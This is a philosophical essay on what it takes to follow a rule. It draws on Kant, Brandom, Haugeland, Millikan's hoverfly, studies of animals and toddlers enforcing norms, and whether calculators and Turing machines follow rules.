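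Fix answers that being liable to make mistakes is not a second ability in addition to getting things right. He quotes Gilbert Ryle, who said that anyone who can spell can also misspell, but that the first "can" describes a competence and the second a liability. Similarly, only something that can walk can trip, but the ability is for walking. The nature of agency can therefore favour following a principle even though every agent might fail to. Fix adds that even perfect mastery does not rule out outside interference, as when a tornado cuts short a walk. This defends the claim that every agent can fail, but an agent stopped by outside interference does not seem to be disobeying a principle.

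Kant helps reconcile the two sides. He says that objective laws apply to a perfectly good will too, but not as imperatives, because such a will needs no "ought" (4:414). Korsgaard's requirement is plausible for commands and advice, since there is little point in telling someone to do what she cannot fail to do. Lavin's logical reading is enough for a standard to apply to her, and for Winch's requirement that it make sense to speak of a mistake. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009) similarly denies that Wittgenstein's remarks on rules can justify requiring that agents be able to fail. It bases the requirement on attitudes, such as resentment, towards those we hold responsible.

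A chess program that lists the legal moves in each position and picks one of them cannot make an illegal move unless it malfunctions. This inability does not explain why the program isn't following the rules of chess, because a person can follow rules she is unable to break. A woman who plays on a website that sends illegally moved pieces back to their squares cannot make an illegal move either. She may be so experienced that she has never noticed the restriction, and she still moves her bishop diagonally because the rules require it. Harry Frankfurt used cases of this kind in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. In his cases, as in hers, the thing that would have prevented the alternative plays no part in what the person actually does.

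Giving the program the ability to break the rules would not help it to follow them. If its engineers made it pick an illegal move once in every thousand games, it would only become worse at chess. The woman can at least *try* to make an illegal move, as a defender might reply, but her trying is relevant because she can recognise the move as illegal. If the program lacks anything that following the rules requires, it is more likely to be the ability to recognise illegal moves than the ability to make them.

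A person who is too honest to lie is a different case. According to the *Introduction*, Aristotle thought that a just person's firm character makes her unable to act unjustly. In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that the person best able to lie about sums is an expert in arithmetic. Both can be true of an honest accountant. She knows how to falsify the books and has the chance every day, so in Kenny's terms she has both the ability and the opportunity. When her colleagues say that she couldn't do it, they are describing her character. She follows a rule against lying if she refuses to sign a false statement *because* it is false. If a brain injury had left her unable to write anything she did not believe, she would conform to the rule, but this would not show that she was following it.

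### Making a rule one's own

The other main idea of autonomy comes from Kant, who held that a person is subject only to laws that she can regard as coming from her own will. The command of a ruler or a god, or her own inclination, is not enough to make a law binding on her. But she cannot make up the moral law as she likes, since Kant thought it was the same for every rational being. He thought that earlier moral philosophers had pictured people as subject to a law from outside, and so had to explain obedience by some interest, such as the hope of reward or the fear of punishment (4:432–433). If the law comes from a person's own will, she needs no such interest to obey it.

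Korsgaard takes up this idea, and *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* reports that her example of someone who lacks autonomy is Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*, who lets Emma Woodhouse guide her and does not act on principles of her own. Harriet can still follow rules. If Emma tells her never to answer a letter on the day it arrives, Harriet may put her pen down because she remembers the rule, and scold herself when she forgets it. She has not asked whether it is a good rule, and she might drop it if Emma did. Most people follow the rules of spelling without asking whether they are good rules, so following a rule cannot require autonomy in Korsgaard's sense.

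Robert Brandom's version is less demanding. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and later work, he takes Kant's idea to be that people are bound only by rules they acknowledge as binding. Harriet acknowledges Emma's rule in this sense, and a chess player who has never wondered why bishops move diagonally still acknowledges the rule that they do. The woman who moved a knight while dusting acknowledged no rule of chess, so she was not bound by any.

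An objection to this view is that if acknowledging a rule also settled what it required, nobody could break a rule they acknowledged. Wittgenstein points out in §202 of the *Investigations* that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. In §258, he imagines someone who decides to write "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. He concentrates on the sensation to fix what "S" means, but afterwards he has only his impression that he is using the sign as before. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that this only means one cannot talk about "right" here.

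Brandom agrees that the two questions must have separate answers. A speaker decides whether to say that a coin is made of copper, but she does not decide what she commits herself to by saying it. If copper melts at 1084 °C, she has committed herself to the coin's melting at that temperature, even if she has never heard the figure. Other people hold her to this commitment, and by making the claim she has given them the standing to do so. They can point out what follows from her claim, ask for her evidence and tell her that she has contradicted herself.

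But if other people's judgement settled what the rule required, whatever seemed right to *them* would be right. Brandom therefore denies that the community's judgement is final. On his account, each speaker distinguishes what others are committed to from what they only think they are committed to, and can draw this distinction even about the majority. Whether this is enough is disputed, because it may only give each person another opinion about what the rules require.

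It is also not obvious that following a rule requires other people. Suppose a woman alone on an island adds 68 and 57 in her head and gets 115. She then counts out 68 pebbles and 57 more, counts them all together and gets 125. She can use the pebbles to discover that she made a mistake, without anyone else holding her to the rule. She could have miscounted the pebbles, but she can count them again. The man with the diary has nothing like this to check his impression against.

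### Commitment to a standard

John Haugeland's essay "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) tries to explain how people can be wrong even when everyone agrees with them. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, introduces Haugeland's distinction between rules that describe behaviour and rules that govern it with Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may match, but if the shopper buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

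Haugeland argues that biology cannot explain the kind of mistake people make about the world. He imagines a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies, having evolved where most of them were poisonous. If a healthy bird rejects a rare harmless yellow butterfly, Haugeland sees no grounds for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one, because its mechanism detects yellow and the butterfly was yellow. Toribio objects that the bird does get something wrong, because avoiding yellow was supposed to help it feed and it may now go hungry. She compares the bird to a man who falls because an optical illusion makes a flight of twelve steps look like ten. His eyes are working properly, but he has still misjudged the steps.

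Toribio thinks the bird lacks something else, namely answerability for its mistakes. She describes Joe, a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis. Joe still says that St. Louis is larger than London. Others can ask him for his reasons, and he can see for himself that they do not support what he said. He should have known better, but it makes no sense to say this of the bird. If Toribio is right, evolution can give a creature's behaviour a standard of success without making the creature answerable for meeting it.

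Haugeland also does not think that conforming to what others do is enough. If everyone in a town began to greet people by touching their left ear, this would be the greeting there. People cannot all be wrong about how to greet one another in the way they were once all wrong about the cause of malaria. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains the two kinds of skill that Haugeland's own account uses. *Mundane* skills enable people to recognise and handle things, for example to tell a deer from a cow. *Constitutive* skills enable them to tell whether what they have found fits the standards for things of that kind. Suppose a farmer sees a deer at the far end of a field, walks closer and sees a cow. These findings conflict only because deer do not turn into cows, and the farmer will not accept that this one has.

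Haugeland uses "commitment" to mean refusing to accept what the rules exclude. Suppose a chess player notices early in a game that both her bishops are on white squares. No legal moves could have put them there, since one bishop starts on white and the other on black, and no pawn has yet reached the far end of the board. A committed player looks for what went wrong, perhaps a knock to the table, and abandons the game if she cannot put it right. A player who did not mind where her bishops were could make the same legal moves, but she would not be holding the game to its rules.

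*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland makes the standards themselves immune to error. He says that changing them changes the game, which is plausible for chess but not for the rest of the world. If all cats turned out to have been robots, he would have to conclude that there had never been any cats. It is more natural to say that people had been wrong about what cats are. The objection is serious for his account of knowledge, but it matters less for following rules, because a person can be committed to a standard and still discover that she had misunderstood it.

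Haugeland's account also helps explain what the phrase "of its own" adds to interests and goals. Other people can judge what a trained dog or a calculator does, but nobody can be committed to a standard on someone else's behalf. The follower must hold her own steps to the rule, whether or not she wrote it or thinks it a good one. This may require only the goal of getting the steps right.

### Being free from control

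People who build robots often use "autonomous" for a machine that gets by without anyone steering it. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden noticed that researchers had two conflicting ideas about this. On one view, a creature that merely reacts to its surroundings, like an ant winding its way around obstacles, has little autonomy. On the other, a robot that carries out a plan its programmers gave it is only their puppet. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, reconciles these ideas by treating autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions:

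- how far the creature's responses depend on its own history and not only on its present surroundings;
- how far the mechanisms that control it developed by themselves, without anyone imposing them;
- how far it can reflect on those mechanisms, or change them to suit its wider concerns or the problem it faces.

Boden gives the example of simulated insect-like robots whose control networks evolved over many generations, with researchers keeping those that did best at a task. When a robot did not need both its whiskers and its eyes, the whiskers sometimes lost their connections to the network and the eyes took over the spare units. Nobody had planned this, so the robot scores well on self-generated control. But nothing in this history gives the robot the power to withhold a response when the conditions for that response are met. It also need not treat any of its movements as a mistake, even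 if the researchers discard it for walking into walls.

Boden's third dimension is closer to adopting a rule, but it does not require a standard either. She points out that a program can change its own rules by random mutation and selection, a process modelled on evolution, not conscious reflection. Such a program may replace a rule that performs badly without judging that anything it did was wrong.

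Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, suggest that the core of autonomy is independence, and add that an autonomous system must be able to choose among several goals. They think a chess program falls short because it can do only one thing. The goals need not be new, since a person choosing between television and the cinema may already have had both in mind. A cleaning robot might have two goals, to keep the floor clean and to keep its battery charged. It cleans until the battery falls to 20 per cent, then returns to its charger, and can go on like this for months while its owners are away. This gives it some independence, and even a simple way of selecting goals. But the robot always turns back at 20 per cent unless something prevents it, so turning back is a one-way power in Alvarez's sense. And if it misses a corner, perhaps only its owners regard this as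 a mistake.

People can also follow rules with almost no independence. Suppose soldiers capture a bookkeeper and force him to do the camp's accounts. They tell him when to wake, where to sit and which columns to add, and a guard watches him all day. When he notices that he forgot to carry a digit, he crosses out the total and writes the right one. He is following the rules of addition, although he learned them from teachers and does the accounts under orders.

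## Animals and young children as test cases

The captured bookkeeper has almost no independence, but he wants many things and can say why he crossed out a total. Animals also want things, but they cannot say why they act. If following a rule required only interests and goals, we would expect animals to follow rules. But if having a reason requires language, animals have no reasons, whatever they want. Children of two or three are a useful comparison because they have begun to talk but can say little about why they act as they do.

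### Whether an animal can have a reason

Suppose a dog sees its owner shut a ball in a cupboard, and scratches at the cupboard door. If it then sees her move the ball to a drawer, it scratches at the drawer. We would naturally say that the dog's reason for going to the drawer is that the ball is there. Glock (2009), in *Can animals act for reasons?*, defends this way of talking against "lingualists", who hold that only creatures with a language have the higher mental capacities.

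Glock's argument depends on what reasons are. He holds that a person's reason for taking an umbrella is that it is raining, since the weather is what makes taking one seem a good idea to her. He rejects the view that her reason consists of mental states, such as her belief that it is raining and her desire to stay dry. *Can affordances be reasons* (2023) calls Glock's position factualism. If factualism is right, the dog does not need to think about its own beliefs and desires to have a reason. It only needs to act in light of where the ball is, as it sees it. In *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019), Glock adds that an animal might be able to act for reasons without being able to reflect on them, since these are different abilities. He credits an animal with reasons only if its behaviour is flexible and responds to changing circumstances.

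Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, replies that factualism does not help the case that animals act for reasons. A fact that nobody has noticed cannot move anyone to act, which is why Glock has to add "as A sees them". Davidson had already located the reason in what the agent believes, not in her state of believing it. Keil thinks a fact becomes a reason only when somebody adopts it as one, by treating it as counting for or against an action. The dog's owner can judge its scratching in the light of where the ball is, but the dog cannot. Keil also quotes Glock's 2009 remark that capacities such as the ability to justify one's actions matter, rather than conscious reasoning, and no animal can justify its actions to anyone.

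Keil's reply requires that a creature be able both to *give* its reasons and to *weigh* them. The first requirement seems too strong, because the girl who counts in twos cannot justify "40" either, and it would be odd to conclude that she says it for no more reason than a parrot would. The second is more plausible, but weighing reasons less obviously takes words. Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, argues that animals meet even Glock's own criteria for having a concept of a reason. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, requires less. She thinks an animal can have reasons tied to one kind of situation, provided it can make mistakes there. For instance, a monkey might work out which of two rivals outranks the other but be unable to draw the same inference about anything except rank.

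### Dogs and an unreliable informant

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, examine how to test whether an animal weighs reasons. It is hard to distinguish an animal that responds to a fact from one that responds to the fact *as favouring* something. Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó proposed a solution in 2024. If Amy says it is raining and you then learn that her weather reports are unreliable, her report becomes a weaker reason to believe it is raining, but you have no new evidence that it is dry. Anyone who stops believing her for this reason must have some grasp of how strongly her word supports the belief.

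Melis and Monsó cite an experiment in which a person pointed dogs towards one of two containers. In the first phase she always pointed to the one with food, in the second she sometimes pointed to the empty one, and in the third she was reliable again. In the third phase the dogs tended not to follow her pointing, but they tended to follow a new person's. This looks like distrust of a particular informant, but Niederl and Virányi point out that the dogs had repeatedly followed her to an empty container during the second phase. They may simply have stopped associating her pointing with food, without considering how good her evidence was.

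Another experiment that Melis and Monsó cite used lenses that made a small grape look bigger than a large one. After getting the small grape a few times, chimpanzees began to choose the one that looked smaller. They might have understood that the grapes only *seemed* to have those sizes, or they might have learned to avoid whichever grape looked bigger in its box. Niederl and Virányi think both problems arise because the animals learned that a source was unreliable by being misled by it. They suggest testing animals that learn this another way, for example from other animals.

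A positive result would support Glock, but it would not show that dogs follow rules. A dog could ignore a person's pointing because it is poor evidence, without thinking that the person had broken a rule by pointing at an empty container or that it had broken one itself by going there.

### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, tries to explain how a creature can get something right or wrong without having any reasons. Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot for much of the day and darts after passing females. He does not turn towards a female and chase her. He turns away and accelerates in a straight line so as to meet her further along her path. This works because females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about the same distance, 0.7 metres, and because they cruise at about 8 metres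 per second while he accelerates at a constant rate. The biologists Collett and Land worked out the turn he makes from the position of her image on his retina and the speed at which it moves:

- turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°.

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he turns 130° in the direction indicated by the minus sign. Millikan calls this the proximal hoverfly rule because it concerns only what happens on the fly's retina. By conforming to it, he can conform to a "distal" rule about the world outside, "If you see a female, catch it."

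The fly probably does not represent the formula and calculate with it. Millikan holds that the fly has an unexpressed biological purpose to conform to the formula. He inherited a mechanism that spread because it made his ancestors turn in this way, which brought them to females. The mechanism also makes him conspicuous to predators, but that did not help it spread, so attracting predators is not one of his purposes. A blind male still has the purpose, although he has no disposition to turn. If the wind blows a fly round to face the right way, his movement matches the rule, but he has not exercised any competence.

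This gives Millikan an answer to Kripke's sceptic. If no male had ever seen a female whose image moved at between 500 and 510 degrees per second, the flies' whole history would also fit a "quoverfly" rule, under which the male stays put at those speeds but otherwise follows the hoverfly rule. Millikan replies that the exception plays no part in explaining why his ancestors caught females. Similarly, a fur-lined red coat keeps its owner warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. Even if a blind spot made every normal male stay put at those speeds, she holds, they would all be failing to do what their mechanism is for. Her answer assumes that the quoverfly rule is the more complicated of the two, and so that some properties are more natural than others. She says that she is not defending this assumption.

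An animal can therefore make an error without acting for a reason. Male hoverflies also dart after pebbles and distant birds. A male that chases a bird has conformed to the rule about his retina but not to the rule about females. He has failed at something, even though he had no reason for what he did and never finds out.

Animals can also acquire such purposes by learning. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will avoid that taste afterwards. If it eats soap and then falls ill, it acquires the biological purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if no rat has had that purpose before. By the same reasoning, a circus poodle has a biological purpose in riding a bicycle, because it is using the capacities that got its ancestors food. Winch's dog with the sugar on its nose would also have a biological purpose.

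But a biological purpose may do the animal no good. If a rat catches an infection just after eating corn, it will have the purpose of avoiding corn, even if corn is the only food available and it will starve. A hoverfly that darts after a bird may attract the bird's attention and be eaten. A biological purpose is therefore different from an interest, in the sense of what is good for a creature. Millikan's account also does not require the creature to care about anything.

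### Having a function and following a rule

Hearts have biological purposes in the same sense, and Millikan herself uses the example that a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a noise. A heart that beats irregularly is failing at something, but we would not say that a healthy one follows a rule. An obvious objection to her account is that it explains what a mechanism is for but not what it is to follow a rule.

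Some readings of Kripke's puzzle make this objection more pressing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olivia Sultanescu and Claudine Verheggen think that a solution must show how people use words intentionally. Pettit similarly holds that someone who actively follows a rule must control what she does consciously and intentionally. An air-conditioning system controls the temperature of a room without trying to. On this view, the hoverfly is much closer to the air-conditioning system than to Pettit's cook.

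Millikan could reply that she never claimed the fly follows a rule as people do. She distinguishes between merely coinciding with a rule, purposefully conforming to an unexpressed rule, and purposefully following a rule that one has expressed to oneself. People do the last of these, but she thinks it depends on unexpressed purposes. As Kripke's sceptic points out, a rule that a person expresses to herself is open to deviant readings, so at some point she must simply have the purpose of being guided by it in a certain way. Millikan holds that this purpose comes from evolution and the person's training, so people who share a biology and an education in arithmetic will mean the same by "plus".

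Millikan's account is a serious answer to the question of what fixes the rule, and it suggests a way to stop Boghossian's regress, but it is less satisfactory on guidance. She says in a footnote that she will try only to show that there is a fact about what a person means, not to find anything before the mind that justifies the person's next step. Someone who thinks this is all that following a rule requires can give up the reason premise and keep the guidance premise, since the ancestors' conformity helps to explain what the fly does. Someone who keeps the reason premise should say that the fly's turns are subject to a standard that the fly does not apply. When a male catches up with a pebble and flies off, he shows no sign of taking the chase to have been incorrect.

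### Children who correct a puppet

Human children do show such signs early on. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centres. An adult showed each child how to get a block into a gutter at the end of a board, either by pushing it with a bat or by tilting the board. In some tasks she called pushing "daxing" and treated tilting as a mistake. In others she presented both as things one could do. Then a puppet tilted the board. In the first kind of task it had just announced that it was going to dax, and in the second only that it would show the child something.

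Each child did two tasks of each kind. The researchers separated protests in normative words, such as "It does not go like this!", from instructions, such as "Take the stick!" The three-year-olds made more normative protests when tilting was a mistake (p < 0.01). The corresponding difference among the two-year-olds could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.26). When the researchers also counted instructions, the two age groups combined protested more when tilting was a mistake.

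The experiment is relevant to rules because Max made the same movements in both kinds of task. A child who simply preferred pushing to tilting should have objected equally in both. In a second experiment, 24 three-year-olds all learned a game with building blocks, and Max then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children protested more if he had said he would join the game than if he had said he would rather build, so they were not just objecting to building.

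*Taking Fiction Seriously* (Rakoczy 2008) later found similar reactions in pretend games, where children objected when, for example, a puppet pretended to eat something the players had agreed was soap. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call children's grasp of such rules "agent-neutral" because children apply them to third parties as well as to themselves. Grueneisen (2019) notes that preschool children readily infer arbitrary rules just from watching adults, and often protest in general terms, such as "That's not how it's done!"

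Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, argue that protest alone does not prove that children understand norms. A child might object because Max has disobeyed the adult, because he seems unable to do what he is trying to do, or because he said one thing and did another. The last explanation fits both of the experiments with Max, but not all the later ones. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, made the same act a mistake in one place and correct in another, so whether it was a mistake depended on the place and not on an announcement. Brandl and colleagues classify this study as one where a mismatch between words and actions cannot explain the protest, but disobedience to an adult still could.

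The other two explanations are harder to exclude, but they do not both count against the children having a standard. A child who thinks Max is trying to dax and failing takes his act to fall short of what daxing requires, while a child who only expects the adult to be cross may have no view about whether tilting is wrong. An experiment on group membership makes a general dislike of the act even less likely. Marco Schmidt and colleagues found in 2012 that three-year-olds objected when members of their own group broke game rules but not when outsiders did, whereas they objected to moral wrongs by both.

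*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a different worry, that the rules defining a game are not social norms, so studies of games reveal little about how children learn social norms. This may be right, but a child who holds Max to the rules of daxing is still enforcing rules.

Most of these children grew up in similar surroundings. Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022), in *Children across Societies Enforce Conventional Norms but in Culturally Variable Ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, some of them small-scale. Each child learned a sorting game and then watched another child apparently break its rules. In every society, the observers intervened more often than when the other child followed the rules. How often they intervened, and whether they used words or gestures, varied between societies. The children were all at least five, so the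 study does not show that two-year-olds everywhere would have corrected Max.

### Chimpanzees as bystanders

Studies of property allow a closer comparison between children and apes. In 2011 Federico Rossano and colleagues had a puppet take or throw away objects belonging to itself, to the child or to a third person. Two- and three-year-olds both protested about their own things, but only the three-year-olds protested more about a third person's things than about the puppet's own. A child who protests when she loses her own hat may just want it back, but this is a poor explanation for protesting when the hat belongs to someone else.

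Riedl and colleagues (2012), in *No Third-Party Punishment in Chimpanzees*, gave chimpanzees the chance to punish another that had stolen food. Dominant animals retaliated when the food was their own, but they did not punish thieves who took food from others, even when the victim was a relative. Their retaliation shows that they had an interest in the food and resented losing it, or at least acted to punish the thief, but not that they thought the theft was wrong.

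The lack of punishment for thefts from others is harder to interpret. The chimpanzees may have had no view about these thefts, or they may have had one and not acted on it. People often see a wrong and do nothing about it, and punishing a thief can be risky. The experiments with children have the same problem. Children who rarely helped Max during the warm-up also tended to protest less later, and Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that some of them had noticed his mistakes but were too shy to object.

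Researchers have also looked for reactions short of punishment. In *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2015) showed chimpanzees videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant. The viewers watched these for much longer than videos of hunting or of fights between adults, but they were not generally more agitated. They may have recognised that something was wrong, as the researchers suggest. But we would also expect an animal to look longer if it found the scene unusual or disturbing, so looking time is even weaker evidence than protest for disapproval rather than surprise.

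Reviewers disagree about how much an animal must understand to have norms. Westra and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Animal Normativity*, propose setting this question aside and looking for "normative regularities", which they define as socially maintained patterns of conformity within a community. This makes field studies easier, because researchers can observe whether others in the group make an individual conform. But animals could do that by attacking whatever annoys them, so such a regularity might just be pattern-governed behaviour trained by other animals. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and Nonhuman Norms*, are sympathetic to the idea of animal norms but describe the evidence as only suggestive so far. An ape would provide more direct evidence if it corrected another's move in a game when it had nothing to gain, but ignored the same move outside the game.

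### Whether interests and goals are enough

Interests and goals do not seem to be sufficient for rule-following. A rat that avoids soap wants food and has an interest in not being poisoned, and a chimpanzee that retaliates against a thief is pursuing a goal, but neither has to treat anything as incorrect to do this. Human infants want milk and company long before they correct anyone. Some of these creatures may apply standards that nobody has yet found a way to detect, but evidence of their wants would not be enough to show that they do.

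These experiments could not show whether interests and goals are necessary for following a rule, because every animal and child in them had both. The hoverfly shows that something can succeed or fail without caring. This is a problem for the view that error itself requires interests, but not for the narrower view that following a rule does.

The experiments bear on which interests rule-following could require. The children lost nothing when Max tilted the board, and they won no prize if he picked up the bat. Some may have wanted to please the adult or help Max, but a child who called out "It does not go like this!" may have wanted only that he dax properly. If so slight a goal is enough to satisfy the interest premise, its defender can cite every such child as support, but she cannot use them to show that following a rule requires hunger, fear or some other stake for the follower.

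## What a machine does when it executes a program

A pocket calculator presumably wants nothing, unlike the chimpanzees, the rats and the children who corrected the puppet, yet it adds more reliably than any of them. It is also easier to study, because engineers built the rule for addition into its circuits and can explain what every part does.

### Turing's human computer

In 1936, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. When Turing (1936) set out to define which numbers one can calculate by finite means, he compared his machine with a man doing the calculation. The man writes on squared paper, and what he does next depends only on the symbols in front of him and his state of mind. Turing allowed only finitely many symbols and states of mind, and justified these limits by the limits of human cognition, as *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the 'Finitude' of Language*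 points out. The man may go away and forget what he was doing, as long as he leaves a note explaining how to continue, which then replaces his state of mind.

Suppose he finds a row of 1s and 0s and the following note:

- Start at the right-hand end of the row.
- If the square contains 1, change it to 0 and move one square to the left.
- If the square contains 0 or is empty, write 1 there and stop.

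If the row is 1011, he changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to 1, which leaves 1100. 1011 is binary for 11 and 1100 is binary for 12, so he has added 1. But he need not know that the marks stand for numbers. He follows the rule in the note and merely conforms to the rule for adding 1.

Turing's machine replaces the man with a device that reads a tape one square at a time. For each internal condition and each symbol, a table specifies what the device prints, which way it moves and which condition comes next. *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games* (Lupacchini, 2026) quotes the logician Robin Gandy, who stressed that the analysis behind this definition never mentions calculating machines. The analysis is about people, a point that Wittgenstein, whose Cambridge lectures Turing attended in 1939, put more bluntly: "These machines are humans who calculate."

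Commentators disagree about what he meant. Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, thinks he was crediting Turing with a model of a human being who works step by step from a rule, without thought. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, also reads the remark as approving, whereas Stuart Shanker found it obscure and used it against Turing. If Floyd is right, the only rule-follower Turing's definition describes is a person, so the definition leaves open whether a machine built to carry out the same table of instructions also follows rules.

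Wittgenstein went on to describe an instruction that nobody could carry out. Suppose someone has a numbered list of rules, each for writing a series of digits. One rule is to write the first digit of rule 1's series, then the second digit of rule 2's, and so on. If this rule is itself number 10 on the list, its tenth digit is defined only as its own tenth digit. As Lupacchini explains, that is not an instruction. A person who reaches this point can see that the rule no longer specifies what to write. A machine built to carry out the list might look up rule 10 again and again, each step exactly as its table prescribed. Engineers could add a check for such circles, but they would add it because they themselves had seen that the instruction was empty.

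### One step of addition

To add 1 and 1 in binary, one writes 0 and carries 1. A circuit called a half-adder does this with two input wires and two output wires, one for the sum digit and one for the carry. The carry comes from an AND gate, whose output is at a high voltage only when both inputs are. In a simple version of this gate, two transistors are connected in series, and each acts as a switch that closes when its input rises to, say, 5 volts. Current flows only if both are closed. The sum digit comes from an XOR ("exclusive or") gate, whose output is high when exactly one input is high.

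When both inputs are high, the carry wire rises to 5 volts and the sum wire stays near 0. Someone who knew how the transistors worked could predict this and every other step the circuit takes without ever having heard of addition.

Engineers usually read a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0, but they could do the reverse. In the table below, the carry digit comes before the sum digit.

| Input voltages | Carry wire | Sum wire | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
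|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low | 0 and 0 give 00 (zero) | 1 and 1 give 11 (three) |
| low, high | low | high | 0 and 1 give 01 (one) | 1 and 0 give 10 (two) |
| high, low | low | high | 1 and 0 give 01 (one) | 0 and 1 give 10 (two) |
| high, high | high | low | 1 and 1 give 10 (two) | 0 and 0 give 01 (one) |

On the inverted reading, the AND gate is an OR gate, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The whole circuit adds its two inputs and then adds one more. A larger adder built on the same plan gives 125 for 68 + 57 on the usual reading and 126 on the inverted one. Kripke's quus agrees with plus when both numbers are below 57. These two readings disagree about every sum, yet no measurement of the voltages supports one over the other.

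The circuit embodies a definite relation between voltages, which limits how it can be read. However one assigns 0 and 1 to the high and low voltages on each wire, an AND gate never becomes an XOR gate. But the relation is not yet a rule about numbers. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, makes the same point about Turing's machines, which manipulate strings of symbols. To say which function of numbers such a machine computes, one must first say which string stands for which number. There are endlessly many ways to do this, and some are so contrived that they would let a simple machine "compute" almost anything. The obvious way to exclude these is to require that people be able to compute the correlation between strings and numbers, but Rescorla argues that this makes it circular to analyse computability in terms of Turing's machines.

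### When a machine goes wrong

Kripke considered whether one could answer his sceptic by appealing to a machine. Jones might say that by "plus" she means the function that a certain machine embodies. But a machine can break. If a wire melts and a calculator shows 115 for 68 + 57, its owner will say that it has malfunctioned and really embodies addition. Kripke replied that whether it has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. Another engineer might have wanted a device that changes its answer when a wire melts, perhaps to warn her that the room is too hot, and for her it would be working perfectly. So Jones cannot use the machine to establish what she means, because one must know what its designer intended before one can tell which of its outputs are correct.

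Wittgenstein had made a similar point about a pianola, a piano that plays itself from a roll of punched paper. Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, highlights Wittgenstein's example of a pianola in poor condition, which hisses and bangs instead of playing notes. The example is a problem for the view that the holes in the roll mean whatever notes they produce. If the holes instead mean the notes they would produce in a pianola in good condition, one must already know which notes are right to say what good condition is.

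In §193 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein adds that people talk as if a machine's parts could move in only one way, forgetting that they might bend, break or melt. Floyd dates the first draft of this passage to just after his conversations with Turing in the summer of 1937. She reads it as a warning against projecting the necessity of a rule onto the physical machine, whereas Kripke and others have read it as an attack on the idea that minds are like machines. On her reading, the rule that 1 and 1 make 2 still holds when an actual gear slips.

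Kripke may be wrong that only a designer's intention can determine what counts as a malfunction. A heart can fail although nobody designed it, and Millikan would explain this by what hearts did for the animal's ancestors. Manufacturers likewise kept copying certain circuits because those circuits added correctly, so a faulty calculator might still be malfunctioning even if its designer had died and left no plans. But this explanation also goes beyond the machine's present state, to its history, and it shows only that the machine has a standard to meet, not that it applies one.

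### Calculating by accident

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (part V, §2), Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines a machine that came into existence by chance and produces the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. He says that mathematical signs must also have a use "in mufti", that is, in civilian clothes. People use "500" to order chairs for 25 rows of 20, and Wittgenstein thinks such uses make a game with signs into mathematics. If the signs had no such use, rearranging them would not be a calculation, just as rearranging the chairs is not.

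Wittgenstein here denies that the accidental machine calculates, but it is less clear what his remark implies about an ordinary calculator. An accountant pays people according to the numerals on her calculator, so those numerals do have a civilian use. One could conclude that the calculator itself calculates, or that the accountant calculates with it. Wittgenstein doesn't settle which is right in this remark, or mention whether the machine has interests.

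Shanker (1987), in *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis*, defends a stronger conclusion, that "mechanical rule-following" is a confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes Turing's claim that his machines could do anything one could call "rule of thumb" or "purely mechanical". The word "mechanical" here first applied to human work that takes no ingenuity. A bored clerk can follow a rule mechanically in this sense while thinking about something else. But Shanker argues that this doesn't mean there is a special sort of rule, a mechanical one, that something can follow without understanding it. Penco reports that Shanker distinguishes mechanically following a rule from following a mechanical rule.

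Shanker rejects the idea that understanding disappears if the steps are made small enough. The man with the note has to understand very little, but he must still understand "If the square contains 1, change it to 0", and he can get it wrong. Breaking this instruction into smaller ones would only give him more instructions to understand. If we keep breaking it down until there is nothing left to understand, we have a cause, such as a voltage closing a switch, instead of a rule.

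The argument is persuasive about the man, since he performs each step himself, but it is weaker about machines. It assumes that nothing can understand a rule if it consists of parts that understand nothing. If that were true, people could not understand rules either, unless some of their cells did. Daniel Dennett proposed explaining an intelligent system as a team of less intelligent ones, each of these as a team of still less intelligent ones, and so on down to parts so simple that a switch could replace them. Shanker is right that the switch follows no rule, but this does not show that the whole system follows none.

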